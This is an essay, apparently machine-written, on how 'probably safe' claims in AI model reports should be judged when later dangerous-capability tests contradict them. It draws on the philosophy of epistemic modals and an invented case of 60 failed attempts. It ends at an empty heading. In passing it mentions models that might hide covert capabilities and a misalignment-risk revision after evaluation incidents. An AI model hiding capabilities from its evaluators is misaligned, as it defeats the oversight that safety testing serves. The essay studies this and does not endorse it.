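# Whether "Probably Safe" Can Depend on Tests Not Yet Run: The Meaning and Reporting of Probability Claims About AI Models

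## What a claim of probable safety says, and why later tests raise a puzzle

Before releasing an advanced AI model, developers test whether it can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers publish the results in documents called model reports or system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting these tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), points out that developers then cite the results to support important claims about how risky a model is.

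A safety claim, as the term is used here, is a statement that a model lacks a dangerous capability or is unlikely to cause a given harm. Developers often hedge these claims, writing that a model "probably" cannot do something, that a harm is "unlikely", or that a risk is "low". A hedged claim rests on the tests run so far, and someone may later run a better one. If the better test shows that the model had the capability all along, it is hard to say what, if anything, was wrong with the earlier claim. The claim may have been false from the start, or it may have been a true report of what the evidence supported at the time, and still be one. Philosophers of language have worked on the same question using everyday examples, such as whether it might rain or who might be hiding in the kitchen.

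### From tests to safety claims

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set such thresholds in a published policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical for cyberattack as the ability either to find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or to plan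 and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

Someone then has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the company does this. It assesses the question in a Capabilities Report, which an internal advisory group reviews along with a report on safeguards. The group then recommends to the company's leaders whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

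Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, gives examples of such sentences. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1, the threshold at which it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could stand in for the rare experts whose talent limits the development of novel weapons. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said of cyberattack that Anthropic saw "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". Read literally, this describes Anthropic's evidence, so it would remain true even if an outside tester later elicited such capabilities. "The model falls short of CB-2" is a claim about the model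 itself, and a tester who later elicited CB-2 capabilities would show it to be false. A claim that the model "probably" falls short of CB-2 does not fit neatly into either category.

This problem affects only some of the claims in a model report. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates a descriptive result, such as a percentage on a benchmark, from the normative claim that a model is safe enough or that its developer has adequately mitigated the risks. Later tests bear on the conclusion someone drew from the percentage, but they don't change the percentage itself unless there was a scoring error.

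It is harder to rule a capability out than to rule it in. Ruling it in means showing with high confidence that the model has the capability at the level of concern, and ruling it out means showing with high confidence that it does not. A few clean successes can rule a capability in, but a run of failures is ambiguous because the testers may have done a poor job of elicitation. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and training to bring out a model's best performance on a test. McCaslin and colleagues observe that readers of a model report may be unable to tell whether a low score is due to the limits of the model, the limits of the elicitation, or safeguards that the testers did not try hard enough to get past.

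This is why developers sometimes make a weaker claim. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, after more tests, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. OpenAI did not have to retract its August statement, which had never denied the capability. If OpenAI had written in August that Astra probably lacked the capability, the September finding would have been more awkward for it.

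### Sixty attempts in March

The case that follows is invented, and later sections return to it throughout.

In March a developer gives a model 60 attempts at a dangerous task, and all of them fail. The developer writes in its report that "the model probably cannot do this". It could have run a two-week test with specialist tools, but did not. In June an outside institute runs that test, and the model succeeds in 5 of 20 attempts.

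Two details need fixing. The model is the same in June as in March, with no further training. And "can do this" means can do it with tools that a determined attacker could get hold of, so that the June result bears on the very thing the developer was writing about. (If the developer had meant only that the model cannot do the task without special tools, the two results would be compatible and there would be no puzzle.)

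The March count of no successes in 60 attempts is still correct. We now know that the unqualified claim "the model cannot do this" was false in March, although nobody knew it then, but the developer did not make that claim.

The 60 failed attempts in March were strong evidence against frequent success but only weak evidence against rare success. If each attempt under the March conditions had an independent 1% chance of success, all 60 would fail about 55% of the time (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55). With a 5% chance per attempt, all 60 would fail only about 5% of the time. The test was at best indirect evidence about what would happen once somebody added specialist tools.

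If a man says before a lottery draw that his ticket will probably lose, his claim is not false even if the ticket wins, because a probability claim allows for improbable outcomes. If the March claim is like his, the developer did nothing wrong. But nobody could have known more about the ticket before the draw, while the developer could have learned more about the model with two weeks' work. A closer comparison may be a traveller who says that the last train has probably gone, when an unread timetable in her pocket shows that it has not. We might say that she was wrong, or only that she should have checked the timetable.

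### True, warranted, or due for retraction

Those two replies to the traveller answer different, easily confused questions: whether the March claim was true, and whether the developer had warrant for it. A developer has warrant for a claim if it has good enough grounds to make it, whether or not the claim is true. A developer that ran no tests and guessed could make a true claim without warrant. One that ran every feasible test and still missed the capability would have had excellent warrant, however we judge the truth of its claim.

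METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has challenged the warrant for a claim of low risk. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. That objection alone does not settle whether the risk was in fact very low.

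In June, the developer could retract its March statement, that is, take it back, without admitting that it should not have made it. It could write "we withdraw our March statement" and mean only that it no longer stands behind the statement, while still insisting that the statement was reasonable in March. Writing "we should not have said that" would admit a fault. If the fault was skipping the two-week test, it would have been a fault even if all the June attempts had failed.

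When a developer revises a risk assessment, it is not always clear whether it is correcting the old assessment or making a new one based on new evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, from models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". In the Fable 5.1 system card the next month, Anthropic again attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. This could be either kind of revision, though the word "uncertainty" fits a new assessment a little better.

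### What "probably" might measure

An epistemic modal is a word such as "might", "must" or "probably" used to say what some body of evidence leaves open or supports. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example of someone who does not know her grandmother's travel plans and can truly say "perhaps my grandmother is in Venezuela". Her cousin, who has just learned that the trip there fell through, cannot truly say this, because the two have different information even though the grandmother is in the same place.

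Of the two modal words in the March sentence, only "probably" is epistemic. "Cannot" describes the model's abilities, while "probably", on the usual account, describes how well some evidence supports the claim that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also uses epistemic hedges. One of its main claims is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and one of its listed limitations is that models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". Both can be right, because something that is unlikely given a body of evidence may still be possible given that evidence.

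A number attached to "probably" can mean several things. One is a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. If the developer's chief tester was 90% confident in March that the model could not do the task, her credence was 0.9. A colleague with the same data might have had a credence of 0.7.

Evidential probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. Suppose that before any testing, every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Laplace's rule then gives the probability that the next attempt succeeds as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of attempts plus two. After the March test, the probability that a 61st attempt under the same conditions would succeed is 1/62, or about 1.6%. This figure follows from the data and the starting assumption, so it would be the same even if everyone at the company felt certain that the model was harmless.

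A model's failure rate is how often it does the harmful thing under stated conditions, and it doesn't depend on what anyone knows about the model. Success at a dangerous task counts as a failure because it is a failure of safety. Five successes in 20 attempts suggest a failure rate of about 25% with specialist tools, though the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. The rate without the tools may be close to zero, and both figures can be correct because the conditions differ.

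Philosophically, a failure rate can be compared to the bias of a coin. *Physical probability as a propensity* draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between two kinds of probability, and defends the idea that a coin's bias is a physical property, tied to how matter is distributed in the coin, that the coin can have even if nobody knows about it. On this view, the model already had its failure rate with specialist tools in March, when nobody had measured it.

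### Three ways to depend on data that nobody has collected

The statement "the claim depends on tests not yet run" has at least three meanings, and an argument for one may not support the others.

Whether the March claim was true may depend on what an available test would have shown. Evidence in hand is what the speaker, or the speaker's group, knows when making the claim. Evidence within reach is what that group does not know but could find out through a feasible investigation. The result of the two-week test was within the developer's reach. If evidence within reach counts, the claim was already false in March, before anyone had run the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an older Anthropic policy that required the company's final assessment of a model to include findings from external evaluations "when available". This most naturally means findings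 that somebody already has, though a more demanding reading would include findings that somebody could get in two weeks.

Another view is that the claim's truth depends on the evidence of whoever assesses it, including evidence gathered after the claim was made. In June the institute finds the claim false, but a reader in April who had only the March report could correctly have called it true. On this view, it makes no difference whether the test was feasible in March. Even if nobody had invented the specialist tools until May, the institute could still correctly call the March claim false in June.

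The number behind the claim can also depend on how the developer expects tests it has not run to turn out. In March, a careful developer would have known about the test with specialist tools and had some opinion about how it would go. Suppose it gave the model a 30% chance of succeeding. Success would show that the model can do the task, so the developer could not consistently have been more than 70% confident that the model cannot. This limit applies in March whatever happens in June, even if nobody ever runs the test, because it depends on what the developer expected in March. A person can accept this sort of dependence and reject the other two.

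### Four families of view

Contextualists hold that the situation in which someone makes a claim determines which evidence decides whether it is true, but they disagree about whether evidence within reach counts or only evidence already in hand. Relativists hold that the claim's truth depends on the evidence of whoever assesses it, so the verdict can differ between assessors. Expressivists hold that "probably" expresses or recommends a degree of confidence rather than describing a body of evidence, so the March claim has no truth value that depends on evidence. Others take the claim to report a failure rate. In their view, it was true or false in March because of how the model behaves under the relevant conditions, regardless of what anyone knew or could have found out.

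## The view that the claim is fixed by the evidence in hand or within reach when it is made

When someone says "it is raining here", her location determines which place the sentence is about. Contextualists think that the situation similarly determines which body of evidence a claim with "might" or "probably" is about. If they are right, the March claim was already true or false when the developer published it, and the June test could only show which it was.

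### Evidence in hand

The simplest version of contextualism counts only the speaker's own knowledge. John MacFarlane (2008), in *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive*, calls this version Solipsistic Contextualism and argues against it. On this view, "Joe might be running" is true if nothing the speaker knows rules out that Joe is running, and "Joe must be running" is true if what she knows rules out that he is not. Huw Price (1981), in *The Problem of the Single Case*, describes and rejects a similar account of "probably", on which "it is probable that q" means that a rational person with the speaker's actual evidence would be fairly confident that q.

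This view explains why people use words like "might" and "probably" so freely. If someone asks whether Joe is in Boston and you have no idea, "he might be" is a good answer. It would be reckless if its truth depended on what everyone else knew, or on what you could find out with some effort. Similarly, a developer can write "probably" after 60 attempts without first running every other test it can think of.

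This view also explains why "Joe might be in Boston, but I know he isn't" sounds contradictory. If the first half means that the speaker's knowledge doesn't rule out that Joe is in Boston, the second half contradicts it. Both halves of "Joe might be in Boston, but he isn't" could be true, because Joe could be elsewhere without the speaker knowing it. But someone who asserts that Joe isn't in Boston presents herself as knowing it, which conflicts with her saying that he might be there.

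People with different evidence can also both be right. The philosopher Keith DeRose (1991) described a woman, Jane, whose husband has had a test that can rule out cancer. The result is negative, but only the doctor has seen it. MacFarlane, in *Epistemic Modalities and Relative Truth* (2003), reports DeRose's view that Jane can truly say it is possible her husband has cancer, and the doctor can truly say it is not possible.

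Jane might instead say that she doesn't know whether her husband might have cancer, because only the doctors know. Dowell (2011), in *A Flexible Contextualist Account of Epistemic Modals*, takes this variant from Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies. Jane knows that her own information doesn't rule out cancer, so she must mean that she doesn't know whether the doctors' information rules it out. The evidence in hand can therefore belong to a group, which in a model report is presumably the developer's staff.

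"The model probably cannot do this" may have been false even relative to the evidence the staff had in March, which was the 60 failures and whatever else they knew about the model, similar models and the tools an attacker could get. Suppose that before those 60 attempts they thought there was a 50% chance that the model could do the task with such tools, and that a model that could would still have an 80% chance of failing all 60 attempts without them. The 60 failures then raise the probability that the model cannot do the task from 50% to only about 56% (0.5 ÷ 0.9). If "probably" requires a higher probability than that, the claim was already false on the evidence the staff had before the June test.

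### Sally and Joe

In MacFarlane's best-known case against the simplest version, you overhear Sally in a coffee queue saying that, for all she knows, Joe is in Boston. You saw Joe an hour ago in Berkeley, California. Sally surely didn't speak falsely, since she was only commenting on what she knew. But if she had said "Joe might be in Boston right now" instead, MacFarlane finds it natural to say that she would have spoken falsely. If only the speaker's knowledge counts, the two statements mean much the same thing and should get the same verdict.

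Sally's own reaction supports the same conclusion. George, standing with her, says that he has just seen Joe, so Joe can't be in Boston. Sally would naturally reply that she was wrong. It would be very odd for her to agree with George and add that she stands by what she said a second ago.

Sally also can't be taking back a claim that Joe was in Boston, since she never made one. MacFarlane contrasts her with someone who tells you of a rumour that you are leaving California. If you answer that this is completely false, that person has nothing to take back, because the rumour did exist. Sally does take something back, and the only thing she asserted was that Joe might be in Boston.

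None of this implies that Sally should have kept quiet. If all the evidence available to Sherlock Holmes points overwhelmingly to the butler, Holmes is justified in naming the butler, even if the butler turns out to be innocent and the accusation is therefore false.

A defender of the simplest version could reply that people are confused about what "might" means, and that Sally has no reason to take anything back. MacFarlane thinks this attributes too much error to speakers, and he asks why the confusion doesn't spread to similar words. If you call Joe tall because he is the tallest graduate student in the department, and someone objects that he is shorter than nearly every player in the NBA, you don't say that you were wrong. In the 2003 paper, MacFarlane adds that the reply undercuts the case for contextualism itself. DeRose's argument from Jane and her doctor also relies on what ordinary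 speakers say. A contextualist who trusts Jane when she makes a claim needs some reason to distrust Sally when she takes one back. (How many people share MacFarlane's reactions is a question for experiments, which a later section describes.)

Most contextualists accept the point about Sally and count the knowledge of everyone in the conversation. George knew where Joe was, so Sally's claim was false when she made it, and she takes it back once George tells her. She and George can also disagree about whether Joe might be in Boston, because both are talking about what the two of them know.

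### Evidence within reach

Counting what more people know doesn't help when nobody knows the relevant fact. The philosopher Ian Hacking (1967) imagined a salvage crew looking for a ship that sank long ago. Using an old log, the mate miscalculates where it went down and says that the wreck may lie in a particular bay. A more careful reading of the log shows that the ship must have gone down at least 30 miles further south. Hacking thought that the mate's claim was false, even though nothing anyone knew at the time ruled out the bay. He concluded that whether such a claim is true depends partly on what people could learn through a "practicable investigation", such as reading the log again.

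Philosophers sometimes credit G. E. Moore with the simplest version of contextualism for "possible", but he seems to have wanted a wider account of "probably". In his *Commonplace Book* he allowed that facts nobody knows can make something likely or unlikely, provided the speaker "easily might know" them. The traveller with an unread timetable in her pocket easily might know what it says. It is less clear that a developer "easily might know" the result of two weeks' work with specialist tools, so the March claim might pass Moore's test even though it would fail Hacking's.

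Paul Teller (1972) showed that a group can have a fact within reach without doing any research. In his example, a rich man called McRich has been murdered. One detective, Sleuth, knows that McRich's nephew was ten miles from the scene all evening. Another, Private Eye, knows that the murder took place between 7 and 8 p.m. Each thinks the nephew might have done it, until they compare notes and realise that he couldn't have. Teller found it natural for them to say that it had only *seemed* possible that the nephew was the murderer. He suggested that whether something is possible depends on the group's distributed knowledge, meaning whatever follows from all the facts its members know between them.

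Something similar could easily happen inside a company. Suppose one team knows that all 60 attempts failed at the same step, and another knows that anyone can buy a tool that performs that step. Neither team alone has much reason to doubt the claim that "the model probably cannot do this". But the two facts together make the claim look false, and the company already had both in March.

DeRose's 1991 account has room for all of these cases. As MacFarlane adapts it, "it might be the case that p" is true when two conditions hold:

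- no member of the relevant community knows that p is false;
- there is no relevant way for members of that community to come to know that p is false.

On DeRose's account, the speaker's intentions help determine who belongs to the community and which ways of finding out count as relevant. If the community is the speaker alone and no way of finding out is relevant, the account gives the same results as the simplest version. If rereading a log counts as relevant, the account gives Hacking's verdict on the mate.

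### Was the March claim false because of a test that nobody had run?

If evidence within reach counts, the obvious answer is yes, because the two-week test would have shown that the model can do the task.

In the salvage ship case, however, the log already contained the information that ruled out the bay, and the mate misread it. In March there was no record of the model succeeding with specialist tools, so we have to ask what the test *would* have shown. If the model succeeds in 25% of attempts with those tools, 20 attempts will produce at least one success more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.75^20 ≈ 0.997), so the question has a fairly clear answer. If the rate were 5%, all 20 attempts would fail about 36% of the time, and it is doubtful whether there is any fact about what the unrun test would have shown. A contextualist could allow for more attempts, but would then have to decide how many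 were feasible.

An unread record is a better match for Hacking's case. Suppose that the transcripts of the 60 attempts showed the model completing every step except one, and that nobody had read them closely. Dowell discusses a similar example from von Fintel and Gillies, in which the detective Schmolmes concludes that the gardener might be the culprit even though his own interview notes conclusively rule the gardener out. Von Fintel and Gillies treat stored information, such as notes, as part of the evidence in hand. On this view, the developer's own transcripts would count against its claim, and nobody would need to decide which further tests were feasible.

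Deciding what is feasible is hard. Dowell remarks that MacFarlane, and separately von Fintel and Gillies, found no determinate and plausible way to specify what lies within someone's "epistemic reach", a phrase from the philosopher Andy Egan. Two weeks seems feasible for a large company. Six months might be feasible too, if the company were willing to postpone a release. The truth of the March claim would then depend partly on the company's budget and schedule, although its wording refers to neither.

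Widening the evidence can make a true "might" claim false but never a false one true, because more evidence can rule possibilities out but cannot bring them back in. With "probably", it can do either. Suppose a developer wrote "the model probably cannot do this" when its own data pointed the other way, but a feasible test would have strongly supported the claim. The claim was false if only evidence in hand counts, but if evidence within reach also counts, it was true by luck, since the developer had no warrant for it.

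### The surgeon and the mate

The main objection to counting evidence within reach is that people say "probably" while admitting that they could find out more. In *Does 'probably' modify sense?* (1983), Price gave the example of a surgeon who tells a patient that the operation has probably been successful, then adds that tests could settle the matter but are painful and expensive, and so best avoided. Price had made the same point in the earlier thesis with a doctor and with a driver who says that this is probably the quickest route but that there is no time to stop and make sure.

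If the results of those tests counted, they would settle the matter, so "the operation has probably been successful" would be true exactly when the operation had been successful. A surgeon who was unsure whether the operation had succeeded would then have to be equally unsure whether her cautious statement was true. That seems wrong, since she says "probably" so that she can make the statement while still in doubt.

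MacFarlane makes a similar point about Hacking's own example. The mate could reasonably say that they might find the treasure here and might find it further south, and then suggest checking the log before anyone dives, because it may rule out one of the two places. This speech sounds fine. But on Hacking's account, the suggestion amounts to admitting that one of the mate's two claims may already be false, so the speech should sound as bad as saying that a friend is in Boston and immediately adding that maybe she isn't.

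These examples show that a speaker can use "probably" and "might" to make a claim that doesn't depend on a test she could run. They don't show that such claims never depend on such tests, and DeRose's account can explain what both speakers say. The surgeon mentions the painful tests and declines them, which makes clear that her claim doesn't depend on them. The mate does much the same when he presents the log as something they have yet to consult.

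The developer in March did neither. If it had written "the model probably cannot do this, though a two-week test with specialist tools would tell us more and we have not run it", its position would have been close to the surgeon's. It wrote only the first half, and a reader could reasonably have assumed that a developer reporting on a dangerous capability had already done the obvious checks.

The two views also differ in how confident the developer could have been in its own claim. Suppose again that in March it gave the model a 30% chance of succeeding in the two-week test. If the result of that test counts, the developer should have published its claim believing there was about a 30% chance it was false. If only the evidence in hand counts, the developer could have been confident that "probably" was the right word while being much less confident that the model would fail the test.

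### Nowhere to stop

MacFarlane's larger argument is that once listeners' reactions persuade us to count evidence beyond the speaker's own, there is no good place to stop. We count George's knowledge because Sally takes her claim back when he speaks. But you also thought her claim was false when you were only standing nearby, and you would think the same if you were listening through a wiretap thousands of miles away or playing a recording a year later. Sally would take her claim back just as readily if a stranger came out of a closet and announced that Joe was just down the hall, though she never had the stranger in mind.

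Disagreements can spread to new people in the same way. MacFarlane imagines two research groups, unaware of each other, investigating whether a species of snail lives in Hawaii. In a bar one evening, one group overhears the other arguing about whether the snails might be on the big island, and joins in. The subject doesn't seem to have changed. To respect that impression, a contextualist has to say that the claims concerned the evidence of everyone investigating the question, including people the speakers didn't know about.

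Limiting the evidence to practicable investigations doesn't match people's reactions either. Mathematicians have checked by computer that every even number greater than 2 and below 10^17 is the sum of two primes. MacFarlane thinks it correct to say that people who once thought there might be an exception in that range were wrong, although they had no practicable way to do the calculation. Similarly, Sally will take back her claim if she comes across Joe's itinerary by chance. If nobody had invented the specialist tools until May, nobody could have run the two-week test in March, and on the view that counts evidence within reach, the test would no longer make the March claim false. Many readers in June would probably still call the claim wrong.

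If we accept everything these reactions imply, "Joe might be in Boston" means that nothing known to anyone who will ever consider the claim rules out his being there. Sally has no grounds for saying anything so strong, and may well have grounds for denying it, yet her remark was an ordinary use of "might". The problem is worse for a published model report. The developer knows that outside institutes will read the report and that some will test the model with better tools. On the widest reading, the developer is claiming that the model's inability will still look likely to every one of them, whatever they find, and hardly any developer could responsibly claim that.

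MacFarlane's dilemma is that our reactions to other people's claims, and to our own past claims, suggest that the relevant body of evidence is wide, while our willingness to make such claims suggests that it is narrow. He concludes that no body of evidence fixed when the speaker makes the claim will account for both.

Price had already argued in his thesis that no compromise would work for "probably". He listed five readings of "the existing evidence", from narrow to wide:

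- the evidence the speaker is actually aware of;
- the evidence reasonably accessible to her;
- the evidence accessible to her in principle;
- the whole present state of the world;
- the whole state of the world, past, present and future, which he called the "God's eye view".

On a narrow reading, two people with different evidence can both be right when one says that something is probable and the other says that it is not, so they are not disagreeing. On a wide reading, people are talking about evidence that they know they don't have, as the doctor and the driver do. Price then argued that "reasonably accessible", the most promising compromise, has the first problem, because one person may have access to classified information that another lacks. Any wider reading has the second problem. Since the readings can be ordered from narrow to wide, each has at least one of the two problems.

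This is a strong argument against any contextualist who applies one reading to every use of "probably". Price concluded that "probably" does not describe evidence at all, and MacFarlane concluded that the relevant evidence is that of whoever assesses the claim. The next sections examine both conclusions. A contextualist can instead reply that the reading varies from one use to the next, or that a single use can have several readings.

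### Several claims in one sentence

Von Fintel and Gillies (2011) defend the view that a single use of a word like "might" carries several readings. In their example, as Dowell retells it, Alex is helping her roommate Billy look for her keys and says "You might have left them in the car." Billy could reply "You're right; let me check" or, if she knows better, say no, because she still had the keys when they came into the house. Both replies sound appropriate, which suggests that Alex was talking about what the two of them know together. The dilemma is that Alex has no idea what Billy knows, so she seems to have no right to make a claim about their joint knowledge.

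They propose that Alex "puts into play" a cloud of propositions rather than one definite proposition: that the keys may be in the car given what Alex knows, given what Billy knows, and given what they know together. On their account, a speaker may make the claim if she has warrant for at least one proposition in the cloud, and a listener may accept or reject the strongest one on which she can reasonably have an opinion. Alex may make the claim because her own knowledge doesn't rule out the car, and Billy may say no because their joint knowledge does.

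On this view, neither party in the 60-attempt case made a mistake. In March the developer needed justification only for the proposition that its own evidence made the inability likely. In June the institute could reject the broader proposition that the developer's evidence and the institute's together made the inability likely.

Their account also allows a speaker to stand by what she said. In another of their dialogues, Alex has said that the keys might be in the car. Billy tells her they are not there and asks why she said that. Alex answers that she never said they *were* in the car, only that they might be, and they might have been. Von Fintel and Gillies use cases like this to dispute MacFarlane's claim that speakers always take such statements back.

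Dowell's main objection is that von Fintel and Gillies don't explain which propositions get into the cloud. Her example is a game of Mastermind, in which one player guesses a hidden pattern of coloured pegs. Pascal, who is guessing, says that there might be two reds. Mordecai, who set the pattern, replies "That's right. There might be." His reply is acceptable. But he knows how many reds there are, so the strongest proposition on which he has an opinion is that what he and Pascal know together leaves open that there are two. That proposition is false if there are not two reds, and if there are, he is holding back what he knows. Von Fintel and Gillies offer their rule for listeners only as a sufficient condition, so they could add another rule to cover Mordecai's reply, but they would have to say what it is.

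The rule also needs changing before it can apply to "probably". If Alex and Billy's joint knowledge leaves open a possibility about the car, then Alex's knowledge alone does too, so the proposition about their joint knowledge is the stronger one. With "probably", there is no strongest proposition, because the model's inability could be likely given everything the developer and the institute know together but unlikely given the developer's evidence alone, or the other way round.

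If the March sentence put several propositions into play, some true and others false, there is no single answer to whether the developer's claim was true. Philosophers may be able to accept that in the case of lost keys, but someone deciding whether to rely on a safety claim needs to know which proposition the developer will stand behind.

### What the speaker meant to include

Dowell keeps the older idea that a speaker normally expresses one proposition, and says that the speaker's intentions determine which evidence the claim depends on. An intention counts only if a normal listener could work it out from the context without too much difficulty, a condition Dowell calls the Publicity Constraint. The intention picks out a group, which may be just the speaker, and the relevant evidence is that group's distributed knowledge, as in Teller's account.

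She then distinguishes two versions of the keys case, because she thinks that people imagine different ones. In the first, Alex knows that Billy searches carefully and has just come out of the garage where the car is. It is then unreasonable, on any reading, for Alex to say that the keys might be in the car. In the second, Alex knows that Billy asks for help at once and has probably not looked in the car. Alex then has good reason to think that their joint knowledge does not rule out the car, and may say that the keys might be there. If it turns out that Billy had already checked, Alex's claim was reasonable but false, and Alex is right to take it back.

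So a developer can responsibly make a claim about a wide body of evidence, which weakens one side of MacFarlane's dilemma. A developer with good grounds for expecting the two-week test to fail could write "probably cannot" in March and mean the claim to cover what that test would find. The developer would be justified in making the claim and would still have to withdraw it in June.

The case is hardest for Dowell when Alex knows nothing about where Billy has looked. Dowell reports that about 150 people read or heard drafts of her paper. After she explained the difference between a claim being good English and having good grounds, most of them thought that Alex lacked warrant for the claim and would have done better to ask "Could they be in the car?" The survey was informal and most of these people were philosophers, so it is weak evidence about speakers in general. But it casts doubt on the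 assumption that such claims are plainly warranted, which MacFarlane's dilemma depends on.

Dowell also argues that a claim often does not look false in hindsight. Emma says that she is going to check the fridge because there might be some ice cream, and finds none. She can still say that it was a good thing she checked, because there might have been some. It would be strange for the person who ate the last of it to call her original claim false. This case is closer to the March claim than a lottery ticket is, because the ice cream was already gone when Emma spoke and she could easily find that out. Dowell's explanation is that when a speaker uses a "might" claim to explain an action, we judge the claim by the best information the speaker could have been expected to have before acting. The same standard would apply if the developer had written "the model probably cannot do this, so we are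 releasing it". We would then have to ask whether we could have expected a developer to run the two-week test before a release. Many people would say yes for a dangerous capability.

Dowell's closest example to a "probably" claim comes from a spy story. Two villains have found evidence that James Bond planted to mislead them, and one says that Bond is more likely in Zurich than in Paris. Bond has bugged the room, and his ally Felix Leiter overhears the remark and says, "That's false. He's more likely in Paris." Some people find Leiter's reply fine and others find it odd. Dowell argues that this is because nothing in the situation shows whether the villain meant to speak for the two men in the room or for everyone then working on the same question. She notes that some people who accept "That's false" balk at "What he said is false". If an institute writes "that is false" about the March report,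 a similar doubt arises, because the institute may mean only that the model can do the task after all.

The main objection to Dowell is that people seem ready to withdraw claims because of evidence they never meant to include. Sally, for example, was not thinking of a stranger in the closet. Dowell can reply that a speaker may intend to include everyone currently engaged in the same inquiry but be wrong about who those people are, which is how she handles the two groups of snail researchers. But this reply covers only people who are part of the inquiry when the claim is made. Someone who plays back a recording a year later was not part of it when Sally spoke, and an institute that tests a model in June may not have been part of it when a claim was made in March. If such people call the original claim false, Dowell has to say that they have misunderstood it, and that a speaker who agrees with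 them has misunderstood it too.

Dowell's account also lets a speaker narrow a claim after it is proved wrong. When Alex protests that she only said the keys *might* be in the car, she may have meant to speak only for herself. But Dowell allows that Alex may have meant to speak for both of them, and narrowed her meaning only after Billy proved her wrong. That would be insincere or self-deceived, but it would pass as normal English, because people usually defer to speakers about what they meant. In June the developer could likewise say that by "probably" it had meant only "given our 60 attempts". The March sentence would not contradict this, and an outsider would have no good way to check it.

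## The view that the claim is judged by the evidence of whoever assesses it

Unlike Dowell, relativists think an institute that calls the March claim false in June has understood the claim and is right.

### Two contexts and one rule

The context of use is the situation in which someone makes a claim. MacFarlane adds the context of assessment, the situation from which someone judges whether the claim is true. Contextualists can accept that there are such situations, but they deny that the assessor's situation can affect whether the claim is true.

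On the simplest version of relativism, "Joe might be running" is true as assessed by Sam if nothing Sam knows when he assesses it rules out that Joe is running. The formal version uses a set, *i*, of all the possible worlds (ways things could be) that some body of knowledge leaves open. "It might be that p" is true relative to *i* if p is true in at least one of those worlds. A contextualist can accept this definition and fill *i* with the worlds that the speaker's knowledge (or her group's) leaves open when she speaks, whereas a relativist fills it with the worlds that the assessor's knowledge leaves open when he assesses. Nothing else changes, so if Sally says "I might be late", her claim is about Sally, whoever assesses it.

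When a speaker assesses her own claim as she makes it, the speaker's context and the assessor's context are the same. The relativist then gives the same verdict as the simplest version of contextualism, and can explain in the same way why people say "might" so freely.

MacFarlane counts "probably" as an epistemic modal but states his rule only for "might". The natural extension is that "probably p" is true, as assessed by someone, if that person's evidence at the time makes p more than 50% likely. Suppose that the developer's evidence in March made it 70% likely that the model could not do the task. The March claim is then true as the developer assesses it in March, and true as assessed in April by a reader who has the same evidence from the report. The model has not changed by June, but the institute has now watched it succeed. On the institute's evidence, the probability that the model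 cannot do the task is zero, so the claim is false as the institute assesses it. A manager at the company who hasn't yet heard about the institute's test would still be correct in June, given her evidence, to call the claim true.

Relativists don't need to ask which tests were feasible in March. MacFarlane says we judge Hacking's mate wrong because Hacking has told us where the ship went down, not because the mate could have reread the log. The same goes for the mathematicians who thought, before the computer search, that some even number below 10^17 might not be the sum of two primes. Their claim was true as they assessed it, but it is false as we assess it because we know the result.

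### What Professor Granger couldn't find

Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson reached much the same view in *Epistemic Modals in Context* (2005). In their example, Myles, a television reporter in Cleveland, says that Professor Granger might be in Prague, because she had planned to go there and nobody around him knows whether she went. Granger, who is on a beach in the South Pacific, is sure that Myles has got something wrong but can't work out what. He seems to have spoken truly, since neither he nor his colleagues knew that she was elsewhere. But if he spoke truly when he said that she might be in Prague, then she might be in Prague, and she knows that she is not.

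The relativist answers that "spoke truly" has two senses. If it means true relative to Myles's own situation, then he spoke truly, but Granger can't infer from this that she might be in Prague, because she has to judge that by what she herself knows. If it means true without qualification, then Granger should deny that he spoke truly. Egan and colleagues admit it is awkward that which step is faulty depends on the sense she has in mind, though they expect any good solution to be awkward.

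They also rely on the way people report each other's opinions. Granger can say "Myles thinks that I might be in Prague." If "might" always concerned the speaker's own knowledge, she would be saying that Myles thinks that, for all *Granger* knows, she is in Prague, which is absurd. Words whose meaning does depend on the speaker, such as "nearby", don't allow reports like this. If Ophelia, in San Francisco, says that there are lots of wineries nearby, Guildenstern can't answer a question about Florida by saying that Ophelia thinks there are lots of wineries nearby. "Probably" behaves like "might" here. The institute can write that the developer thought the model probably could not do the task, and nobody will think this describes the developer's opinion of the institute's evidence.

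### Right to say it, bound to take it back

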